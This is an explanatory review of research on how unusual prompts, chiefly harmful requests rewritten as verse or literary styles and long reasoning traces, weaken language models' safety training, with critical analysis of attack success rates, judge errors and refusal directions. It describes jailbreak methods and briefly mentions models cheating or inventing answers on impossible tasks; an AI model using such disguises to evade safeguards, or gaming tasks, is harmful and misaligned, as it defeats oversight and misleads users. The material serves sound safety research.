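# Unusual and very difficult prompts as a test of language models' trained safety behaviour

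## How a language model gets its default behaviour, and how an unusual prompt tests it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs further to turn them into assistants. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and to behave as a helpful, honest assistant. Most of the training prompts resemble what people ordinarily type, but researchers have also studied what happens to the trained behaviour when the prompt is a poem, a request that follows pages of puzzles, a long argument, or a task with no solution. A model's *trained default* is how it acts after training, including what it refuses, when nothing in the prompt leads it to act differently.

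### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first trained only to predict text. Developers feed it the first part of a document and adjust its internal parameters so that it gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how a base model responds to something close to a question. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. This is reasonable as prediction, since web pages do run on like that. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

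This further training, called *post-training*, follows next-word prediction and teaches a model to act as an assistant through examples, feedback or written principles. Lambert describes three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good replies, and it learns to predict the replies the same way it learned to predict other text. In preference fine-tuning, people compare whole replies to the same request, and a second model (the reward model) learns from these comparisons to score any reply. Developers then adjust the main model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The newest method rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics.

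Safety training uses the same methods. A *refusal* is a reply that declines a request which developers trained the model not to fulfil. The model learns to refuse from examples of declining or from feedback that ranks declining above complying. Current defaults also include responses between refusal and full compliance. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to reason over a written policy, with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits help that stays within the limits. GPT-5 gives fewer flat refusals than the older model o3, and more partial answers and redirections. Counting refusals alone therefore doesn't measure some of what developers now train for.

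The "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. This implies that a small set of examples should be enough for post-training. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he rejects the hypothesis because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changes how a model works through a problem as well as how it phrases the result. Post-training also takes a growing share of computing. DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, used about 147,000 processor-hours for reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and later developers have used more. Lambert used to think that post-training elicits what the base model could already do, but he now expects this to be true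 only of lighter training recipes.

### What the examples leave open

Developers want a model to behave a certain way in general, but they can only train it on finite data, using a measurable substitute for that behaviour, called a proxy. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the gap between the desired behaviour and the proxy as the core of the alignment problem, and proposes testing models on proxies kept out of training as well as on new examples of the proxies used in training. A model that declines a thousand new requests has passed a fairly easy test if they are all phrased like the ones in its training. A prompt is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the examples developers trained the model on. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on the stage of training. Sonnets, for example, are common in pretraining text but presumably scarce in safety training.

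*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, gives two harmless examples of a model's default behaviour lapsing. Essentially all post-training uses dialogues with a fixed layout of user and assistant turns. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without this layout, it treated the request as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file instead of writing a poem. In the other example, the layout was intact, but the user's message was only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a string that occurs in software that calls language models. Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of code.

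But the same post contains cases where safety behaviour extended well beyond the dialogue format. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening of a document presented as instructions for a biological weapon, it changed the subject every time, though nothing marked the text as a conversation. In another experiment, the user's turn described a coin toss between two tasks and broke off just before the result. The model tends to prefer one of the tasks (a probability exercise with dice) and avoid the other (a plan to cause mass harm). When it continued the text, the coin landed on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other 1%. Across fifty variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly even odds. Developers train a model to write the assistant's turns, so continuing the user's turn is far outside that training, but the preference still carried over. Evidently, distance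 from the training examples does not determine which parts of a default will fail.

### Counting failures

A *jailbreak* is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually measure how well a jailbreak works by its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given kind of prompt. Because reading thousands of replies is slow, they often use a *judge model*, a language model that labels another model's replies as safe or unsafe.

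Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests in plain prose, and the judge marks 2 of the replies as harmful, an attack success rate of 2%. The researcher then puts the same requests into an unusual form, and the judge marks 12 replies as harmful. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 6. "Six times as many harmful replies" sounds much worse than "the share of safe replies fell from 98% to 88%", though both describe the same result. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes when the starting figure is low. If the judge had marked 3 replies to the plain requests as harmful instead of 2, the ratio would be 4, and if it had marked 1, the ratio would be 12. In either case, the difference would change by only one percentage point.

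Comparing studies is harder still because "attack success rate" often names different quantities, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Some researchers draw one reply per request, while others draw many and count a success if any of them is harmful. If a single reply is harmful with probability p, at least one of K independent replies is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that draws a harmful reply 1% of the time therefore counts as a success 98% of the time when the researcher draws 392 replies, the number used in one study they examined. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also resampled replies from Llama 2 7B Chat to 160 requests without a jailbreak. With 50 replies per request, at a setting that makes the model's output more random, the success rate reached 83%. An earlier study that drew one reply to each of these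 requests had reported 31% for the same model.

Judges also make errors. If α is the true rate of harmful replies, the measured rate will on average be the judge's hit rate times α, plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both answer harmfully half the time, with a judge that labels about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. These rates would result if the judge caught 76% of harmful replies from one system with 16% false alarms, and 90% from the other with 30% false alarms. Unusual prompts are prone to this problem because they tend to produce unusual replies. If a judge labels verse or garbled text less accurately than prose, the measured rate may change when the model's safety has not.

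Some of the supposedly harmful requests are also innocuous. One of the 160 was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activity category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if fulfilled.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

The most widely used explanation of jailbreaks comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two failure types.

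*Competing objectives* arise when a prompt brings two trained goals into conflict. Post-training rewards a model both for following instructions and for admitting what it does not know. A user who uploads an undated family photograph and demands the exact year, as a bare number with no comment, makes it hard to do both. If the model answers "1974", it follows the instruction without admitting its uncertainty. Jailbreaks of this type create a similar conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

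*Mismatched generalization* occurs when a model can understand an unusual request but its safety training does not extend to that form of request. Suppose developers use only English examples to train a model to point out false assumptions. If a user asks in English when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, the model replies that he won only one. If the user asks in Latin, which the model learned in pretraining, it might give a year in correct Latin because its training to point out false assumptions did not carry over to that language.

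Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Competition is built into the training objective. The formula behind InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, includes a penalty for drifting from the base model and a term for predicting pretraining text, so even safety training balances safety against other goals. Mismatch may grow as models get larger, because larger models understand more kinds of input. The clearest evidence came from requests written in a machine encoding of text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and answered 34% harmfully, compared with 3% for the same requests in plain English. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity".

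Those models are now outdated, and the set behind these percentages held only 32 requests. The researchers who proposed the explanation also acknowledged that they could confirm it only indirectly, because the models were proprietary. Without the training data, saying that "safety training did not cover this form" can simply restate that the model failed on it.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two types but defines them by regions of training data, to make them more precise. Competing objectives covers replies that are marked as both helpful and harmful in the data. Mismatched generalization covers whatever was in the pretraining data but not in the preference data. There will always be such material, because no preference dataset could cover everything in pretraining. The paper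 adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, which covers harmful material that is in the safety data but with too few examples to establish the behaviour firmly.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, hypothesise mismatched generalization and report that one small open model failed more often when several kinds of pressure were combined, though they used only 70 prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) provides a more informative measurement by comparing harmful requests stated outright with harmful aims that a model must piece together from fragments. Two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model replied safely to all of the explicit requests. When they had to infer the aim, 18% of one version's replies and 45% of the other's were unsafe, even though the prompts didn't rely on strange wording.

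### Four kinds of difficulty

"Unusual and very difficult" can mean at least four things, and they put pressure on different parts of a trained default.

A prompt can put a simple request in an unusual form, such as verse or a rare layout, that a person would still understand at once. This is the most direct test of mismatched generalization. A prompt can also give the model a lot of work by surrounding a plainly worded request with long puzzles or lengthy reasoning. Whatever part of the model's processing leads to a refusal must then work amid all that other material.

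A prompt can have an unusual subject even when its form is ordinary and the task is easy. Everyday assistance rarely involves questions about whether the model has experiences or what it would want for itself. Such questions may not call for a refusal, so they test whether the model stays honest and keeps its usual character. Finally, a task may be beyond the model's ability or have no solution. The request is permissible, but the model may invent an answer or cheat instead of admitting failure. This is a case of competing objectives, because training rewards both success and candour.

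Real conversations mix these kinds of difficulty. An argument over many turns can start with a familiar question and end with a strange one, by which point the transcript is also long. Controlled experiments try to vary one kind at a time, and a result for prompts written in verse gives little guidance about impossible tasks.

### Three pictures of a trained default

There are three accounts of what a model learns when it learns to refuse. The first is that it learns a response to familiar surface patterns. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes recent work that finds refusal-centred safety "shallow and brittle", and some researchers locate the effect mainly in the first words of a reply. The second is that it learns a low-dimensional signal, a refusal direction in its activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text), whose strength predicts and influences refusal. However, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced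 Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) cautions that a direction drawn from one refusal template may not cover the variety of natural refusals. The third is that the model learns a character that it usually plays.

Marks and colleagues have developed this last idea into the persona selection model. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a base model has to represent the people in them, so it learns a distribution of possible characters, or personas. Post-training then works like evidence about one character, the Assistant. Each training example shifts probability towards versions of the Assistant that would have given that reply and away from those that would not. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. One predicts the system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do. *A Case for Model Persona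 Research* gives a similar reason to study personas, which is that traits that go together in pretraining text may also go together in situations that post-training never covered.

The best evidence for this view is a surprising generalization. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also expressed a wish to harm people. Insecure code and violence have little in common as text, but someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the same code no longer had this effect, which is expected if the model draws conclusions about character. Marks and colleagues also cite the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that measures how close the model is to its default character.

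Marks and colleagues do not claim that their account is complete. Post-trained models have some features that their base models lack (under 1% in one study), and some of these relate to refusal. Near-gibberish strings can also make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see what such a string would reveal about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues reply that these strings exploit faults in the model and so disrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a failure can count either as a change of character or as a poor portrayal of the same one.

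The three explanations lead to different expectations. If refusal depends on surface patterns, changing the form of a request should weaken it even when the meaning is obvious. If refusal depends on a signal in the activations, a demanding task could weaken that signal even when the request is plainly worded. If the default is a character, the subject and the history of the conversation should matter most, and verse should matter mainly insofar as it suggests a different speaker. More than one explanation could be true of the same model, since a direction in the activations might be how the model represents what the Assistant would decline to do.

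## Harmful requests written in verse

Verse is a fairly direct test of mismatched generalization because models can usually explain a poem, but a refusal learned from plain instructions may not carry over to a harmful request written in verse.

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested harmful requests written as poems on 25 models from nine providers. They work at Icaro Lab, a research group connected with Sapienza University of Rome. Their abstract gives a 62% success rate for hand-written poems and an increase of "up to 18 times" when a program converted ordinary requests into verse. Both figures are hard to interpret without the paper's tables.

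### The poems and the converted requests

The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing one harmful request. Eight of the requests were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six about cyberattacks, three about manipulating people, and three about AI systems escaping human control. On average, the 25 models gave harmful answers to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for all 20 and GPT-5 Nano for none. Piercosma Bisconti, quoted in eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, said that he and five colleagues had worked on the poems and that the results might be understated "because we are bad poets".

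The published tables do not show how the models answered the same 20 requests in prose, so readers cannot tell how much of the 62% is due to verse. Twenty poems are also too few to estimate any one model's rate precisely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 9 of them harmfully (45%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%.

The larger part of the experiment did compare verse with prose. It used 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the industry consortium MLCommons, spread evenly over twelve categories of harm. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each request in verse, and every tested model received both versions, producing about 60,000 replies. The share of harmful replies was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse, a difference of 35 percentage points. The share was higher for verse in all twelve categories, by 25 points for sexual content and 45 for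 privacy violations.

The results differed greatly by provider. The table covers the converted requests, and its last column is the verse rate divided by the prose rate.

| Provider | Prose (%) | Verse (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90 | 72.04 | 62.1 | 7.3 |
| Google | 8.86 | 65.76 | 56.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 6.32 | 62.20 | 55.9 | 9.8 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89 | 70.65 | 48.8 | 3.2 |
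| Moonshot AI | 6.05 | 52.20 | 46.2 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.32 | 46.51 | 38.2 | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.88 | 34.99 | 23.1 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 8.71 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | 5.24 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| All models | 8.08 | 43.07 | 35.0 | 5.3 |

The word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong for these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful replies to verse (0.60%) than to prose (2.27%), and GPT-5 Nano's rate rose by less than one percentage point for verse. The gap between Anthropic's 5% and DeepSeek's 72% suggests that the details of safety training matter a lot. It could also reflect filters that some providers run alongside their models, because the researchers tested each system with its default safety settings.

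The hand-written poems worked better than the conversions, especially on some models that resisted the conversions well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 45% of the hand-written poems harmfully but only 10% of the converted requests. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% and 9%. Perhaps people write more effective poems than DeepSeek-R1 does. The 20 requests behind the hand-written poems may also have been harder to refuse to begin with, but we can't tell without results for the same requests in prose.

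### Could the judges be wrong?

Three open judge models labelled each reply, and the majority label was final. Five people also labelled a sample of 600 replies, and Bisconti and colleagues describe the agreement between the people and the models as strong. The paper's introduction suggests that the sample was 5% of all outputs, but 600 out of 60,000 is 1%.

All three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, Queiroz (2025) objects to this circularity and to outsiders being unable to check the poems, which the researchers withheld for safety reasons. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (Schneier on Security), the security specialist Bruce Schneier also disagreed with withholding the data. Withholding working attacks is defensible, but it keeps other researchers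 from checking whether a poem and its prose version contain the same request.

Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though. If the true rate of harmful replies to verse were still 8% and the judges caught every one, they would also have had to mark 38% of the safe replies as harmful to reach 43%. Even a check of 600 replies should have exposed an error of that size. A smaller bias could still have shifted the result by several points, which would matter most for the models with low rates.

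### Eighteen times, or three times

The abstract of the verse study gives an increase of "up to 18 times", while the introduction gives "up to three times" for the same converted requests. The larger figure fits only Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%, a ratio of 18.9. The next highest ratio is 10.9, for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate rose by only 8 percentage points. The introduction presents "three times" as the maximum across providers, but seven of the nine providers have ratios above 3, and the highest is 9.8. The ratio for all models together is 5.3, which is a better summary than either published figure.

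*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports tests of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The model answered 10.44% of the prose requests and 46.92% of the verse requests harmfully. The difference is about 36 percentage points, and the ratio is about 4.5 (46.92 / 10.44).

If b is the rate of harmful replies to prose and d is the increase for verse in percentage points, the ratio of the two rates is (b + d) / b, or 1 + d/b, so the same increase gives a larger ratio when b is smaller. If Qwen3-14B had started at 2% and risen by the same 36 points, the ratio would have been about 19. If it had started at 30%, the ratio would have been 2.2, although the number of additional harmful replies is the same in every case.

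The ratio also cannot exceed 100 / b, because no rate can exceed 100%. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, started at 22.92%, so its ratio could not have gone above 4.4 even if it had answered every poem harmfully. Its rate for verse was 77.19%, the highest of the 25 models, and it rose by more percentage points than Qwen3-Max's did. But its ratio is only 3.4, so a ranking by ratio would place it among the less affected models.

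The starting rate also distorts the comparison behind Bisconti and colleagues' claim that verse causes a much larger shift than MLCommons's own jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the rate from 20.11% to 39.93%, and verse raised it from 8.08% to 43.07%, so the final rates are only three points apart. Most of the difference between the two increases comes from verse's lower starting rate, and even the starting rates are not really comparable because MLCommons used a different evaluation system.

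### Taking the poems apart

A poem differs from an instruction in many ways at once, including rhyme, metre, word order and imagery. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out which of these lead Qwen3-14B to give harmful replies. Using 30 prose-verse pairs, they removed each poetic device from poems that had drawn a harmful reply and added it to prose requests that the model had refused. If rhyme causes the failure, removing it should restore refusals and adding it should lead to harmful replies.

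No single poetic device had a large effect. On average, adding or removing one changed the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme led to refusals for 5 of the 30 successful poems, and adding rhyme turned 7 of the 30 refusals into harmful replies. In one example, a poem still worked after the researchers had removed several features of its metre, and the model refused only when almost nothing poetic was left. The researchers concluded that irregularities accumulate until the model stops refusing.

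In all seven cases where adding rhyme led to a harmful reply, the researchers had also replaced explicit harmful words with less explicit ones to make the lines rhyme. They therefore tested vocabulary separately. Moving the explicit terms from the prose into the poems changed the safety of the replies, but exchanging fairly neutral words did not.

This is probably the most informative result in the paper. Qwen3-14B seems to have been refusing partly because certain words were present, and poems tend to avoid those words. The result supports the idea that safety training teaches models to respond to surface patterns, including vocabulary. It may also explain why no single poetic device was decisive, since rhyme, metre and metaphor can each lead a writer to drop a blunt word.

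The samples are small. A result of 5 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 34%, and 7 out of 30 with a rate between 12% and 41%. The poetic devices are also hard to vary separately, as Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge, because changing the rhyme also changes the sound, the syntax and often the words. The 16% is therefore a rough average over changes that rarely affected only one feature.

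### What the attention patterns contain

Sorokoletova and colleagues also recorded Qwen3-14B's attention weights while it generated the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each reply. These weights determine how much each earlier word contributes to the calculation when the model produces a new one. The researchers then reduced the weights to 72 numbers per prompt, covering three stages of the reply, four groups of layers, and six kinds of material in the prompt, such as figurative language, technical terms and punctuation.

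They trained simple classifiers on these 72 numbers. One classified prompts as prose or verse and was right 98.5% of the time. Two others predicted whether the reply was safe or harmful, one for prose prompts and one for verse. They were right about 67% and 66% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. More flexible classifiers predicted safety no better, so the weak result was probably not due to using simple ones.

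Verse and prose produce clearly different attention patterns in Qwen3-14B, so mistaking one for the other does not seem to be why the model fails. These differences have little to do with whether it refuses. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model handles style separately from harmful content, so recognising a poem does nothing to trigger a refusal.

However, format may be easy to detect only because the verse prompts were longer, on average 3.3 times as long as the prose ones. Attention weights over all earlier words add up to one, so the average weight per word tends to fall as a prompt gets longer. The researchers averaged the weights within each kind of material to keep large groups from dominating, but this does not correct for the effect of prompt length. The strongest signs of prose were high average weights on punctuation and small grammatical words, which one would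 also expect from shorter prompts. Comparing the verse with prose of the same length would help to show whether length explains the result.

The finding that attention weights only weakly predict safety has limits too. Researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain what a model does, and this analysis left out the other parts of the network. What determines refusal may be easier to find in the activations, where other work has located a refusal direction. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest looking there for a direction that represents "poetic processing" and testing whether weakening it restores refusals. They also switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode, so it is unclear whether the model would have detected the harm if it had reasoned about the poem before answering.

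### Whether style alone is enough

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that "stylistic variation alone" can get around current safety training. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the poems also differed from the prose requests in vocabulary and length, and either could matter on its own. A longer prompt gives the model more material to process besides the harmful request. The vocabulary test on Qwen3-14B suggests that an explicit poem is easier to refuse than a veiled one.

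The 35-point increase may measure the effect of verse combined with deliberate disguise. Bisconti and colleagues describe verse as the only change to the requests, but the conversion instructions that Sorokoletova and colleagues reproduce in an appendix called for more than a change of form, including making the original request less obvious. Both projects converted the same benchmark with the same model, DeepSeek-R1, so they probably used the same or similar instructions.

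To set up their method, Sorokoletova and colleagues used 20 prose-verse pairs from the same four areas of risk as the hand-written poems, and people labelled the results. Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect of verse, but they show that requests of this kind can have a high failure rate in prose, which is a reason not to attribute the whole 62% to poetry.

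Other changes of form have had much smaller average effects. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested five models on 370 harmful requests in their original wording and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They produced three of the four mainly by machine translation and checked that the meaning had not changed. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and all but one of those showed fewer harmful replies. The exception was GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where the rate of harmful replies rose from 7.6% to 13.5%.

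Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.9% of the original requests harmfully, and between 6.5% and 14.3% in the other forms. In the verse study, its rate rose from 10% to 67%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar contrast. The studies used different requests and judges, and Zhou and colleagues cut replies short at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some harmful content. Still, a difference this large suggests that unfamiliar wording alone is not enough to raise the rate, and that something more specific about the poems raised it, such as their vocabulary or the way they disguised the requests.

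A small average effect can hide changes in how a model replies to individual requests. Zhou and colleagues found that 5% to 13% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, drew a safe reply in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one other form. When they sent the original wording to two of the models five times, no safe reply became harmful, so chance variation was not the cause. Models also refused, in some other form, 6% to 18% of the harmless requests they had answered in the original wording. Changing the wording therefore led to both harmful replies and refusals of harmless requests, whereas converting requests into verse made most models much more likely to give harmful replies.

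### Small and large models

Bisconti and colleagues report a "scale paradox" in which smaller models consistently resist harmful requests in verse better than larger ones from the same provider. The evidence for this in their tables is mixed. Each row of this table lists a family's models from the smallest tier to the largest, with the percentages in the same order.

| Family | Models | Prose (%) | Converted verse (%) | Hand-written poems (%) |
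|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nano, Mini, GPT-5 | 0.8, 2.2, 1.1 | 1.5, 3.7, 6.1 | 0, 5, 10 |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 | 0.6, 9.7, 5.5 | 10, 45, 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 8.7, 7.8, 10.2 | 64.8, 65.8, 66.7 | 75, 90, 100 |
| gpt-oss | 20b, 120b | 3.9, 0.8 | 23.3, 8.9 | 65, 50 |
| Qwen3 | 32b, Max | 9.7, 2.9 | 69.1, 55.4 | 70, 90 |
| Llama 4 | Scout, Maverick | 11.5, 5.1 | 49.6, 43.4 | 70, 70 |

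The GPT-5 family fits the claim that smaller models do better, although its three models differ little on the hand-written poems, with 0, 1 and 2 harmful replies out of 20. Claude fits partly, since the smallest model did best but the middle one did worst. The three Gemini models are almost level on converted verse. In the other three families the larger model did better on converted verse, by a wide margin for gpt-oss, but the order of the Qwen3 models reverses on the hand-written poems. A model's provider predicts its result much better than its size does.

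One proposed explanation for the paradox is that a small model may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to, and a model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't fulfil it. Wei and colleagues saw this with encoded text, which GPT-4 could read but GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not. If this explanation is right, the small model's low rate of compliance would disappear once it learned to read poems better. Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that small models may refuse more readily whenever a prompt is strange.

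Telling whether a model was cautious or didn't understand the request requires knowing what its safe replies contained. A cautious model would decline, while one that didn't understand would discuss the poem's imagery or answer an innocent version of the request. In the verse study, all of these replies counted as safe. Wei and colleagues put unclear replies in a separate category, which made their comparison more useful. An even simpler check would be to ask each model to restate the poem's request in plain words, and then compare failure rates only for the poems it understood.

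Better understanding cannot fully explain how often models answered the poems harmfully, because gpt-oss-120b answered far fewer of them harmfully than gpt-oss-20b did. Presumably the larger model understood the poems better but was also better at noticing that the requests were harmful, and the second effect was stronger.

Later work has not found a consistent effect of size either. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, embedded harmful requests in short stories for 26 models to analyse. The average success rate was about 71%, and small models did a few points better than large ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven models and other kinds of attack, reports no significant relation between size and robustness, though a sample of seven could reveal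 only a very strong one. The ranking also changed with the judge. Llama 3.1 8B looked the most vulnerable under a rule-based judge, while Mistral 7B did under a judge that assessed content.

### Replications and newer models

Queiroz pointed out in December 2025 that the verse result had not been independently replicated. The experiments on Qwen3-14B and on folktales extend it, but both share authors with the original study. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of literary styles on models released in 2026, also shares authors with that study. It covered 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its five styles included the language of bureaucracy and of medieval theology, but not verse.

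The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, with averages for individual styles between 37% and 65%. On rewritten requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate at 9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 16%, GPT-5.4 at 30%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73% and Gemini 3 Flash at 81%. The differences between providers are about as wide as they were for verse in 2025, and newer models generally still comply with disguised requests much more often than with direct ones.

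These percentages reflect more than the change of style, because each prompt also gave the model a difficult interpretation task, which added competing objectives. The prompts in the folktale study did the same. The judges had instructions to mark a reply as unsafe when in doubt, which probably raised the rates. Model size again made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

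Two models tested in both studies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, gave harmful answers far more often to requests in the five new styles than to requests in verse. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 0.6% on the converted poems and 26% across the new styles, while gpt-oss-120b's was 9% on verse and 56% on the new styles. Some of the difference must come from the added task and the stricter judging, but good results on verse clearly do not show that a model recognises harmful requests whatever their form.

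A model can still refuse reliably on a particular subject. Across all models, 57% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons drew harmful answers, the highest rate of the three risk areas that Galisai and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered none of these requests harmfully, although Opus 4.6 answered 26% of the rewritten cyber requests. Each model faced only a few dozen weapons requests, and a separate filter could have stopped some of the replies. Still, the contrast suggests that a developer can get its models to refuse requests in unfamiliar styles on the subjects it treats as most dangerous.

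One remedy is to restate every prompt in plain words before the model answers it, which should remove the verse and bring the request closer to the training examples. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tests paraphrasing on two models, against attacks other than verse. The effect differed greatly between the models, and on Mistral 7B the attacks succeeded somewhat more often after paraphrasing, although the sample was too small to be sure. Of the four defences tested, reminding the model of its responsibilities reduced successful attacks the most, but this result is also provisional. Paraphrasing might work better on poems, but it could also fail in the same way as the model it protects, because the paraphrasing program has to recognise what the poem is asking for and keep the harmful part visible.

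## Long puzzles and long reasoning

A poem changes the wording of a harmful request, while a long puzzle can leave the request fairly plain but give the model a lot of other work to do first. After that work, the model may no longer refuse. The problem arises mainly for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. This working, called the *reasoning trace*, can run to tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem.

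Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that very long reasoning can weaken refusal. They started from earlier findings that models follow instructions less well after very long reasoning traces, even when the task is harmless. Many researchers had expected longer reasoning to make models safer, because it gives a model more chances to check a request against the rules it learned in training.

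### Short, natural and extended reasoning

Their pilot experiment gave 100 harmful instructions to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. In the minimal condition, the researchers cut the reasoning trace down to a short placeholder. In the natural condition, the model reasoned for its usual length, and in the extended condition, the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The model complied with 27% of the instructions in the minimal condition, 51% in the natural one and 80% in the extended one.

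With 100 instructions, each percentage has a standard error of four or five points, so gaps of 24 and 29 points are unlikely to be due to chance. But the conditions differed in more than length. The extended prompt also asked for thorough, step-by-step work, which may make a model more inclined to follow the next instruction. That would be a case of competing objectives. Comparing the minimal and natural conditions avoids this problem, but it mostly contrasts some reasoning with almost none. s1-32B also complied with about half of the harmful instructions without any pressure to do so, so its refusals were weak to begin with.

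Zhao and colleagues then used the observation to build an attack, and four commercial reasoning models from 2025 gave harmful replies to nearly all the requests. The researchers notified several developers before publishing, so later models may respond differently. The attack's success doesn't explain why it works, and most of the paper examines what happens inside open models.

### The refusal direction

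Each layer of a model has several thousand activations for every token. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the space of these activations largely controls refusal in ordinary chat models. Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3-14B, the open model also used in the follow-up work on verse.

The method is simple. The researchers run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the same position in each, and average them within each set. The *refusal direction* is the difference between the two averages:

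v = (average on harmful instructions − average on harmless instructions), scaled to length one

The *refusal component* of a new prompt measures how far its activations point in this direction. If h is the activation of the last input token, the component is R = h · v, calculated by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results.

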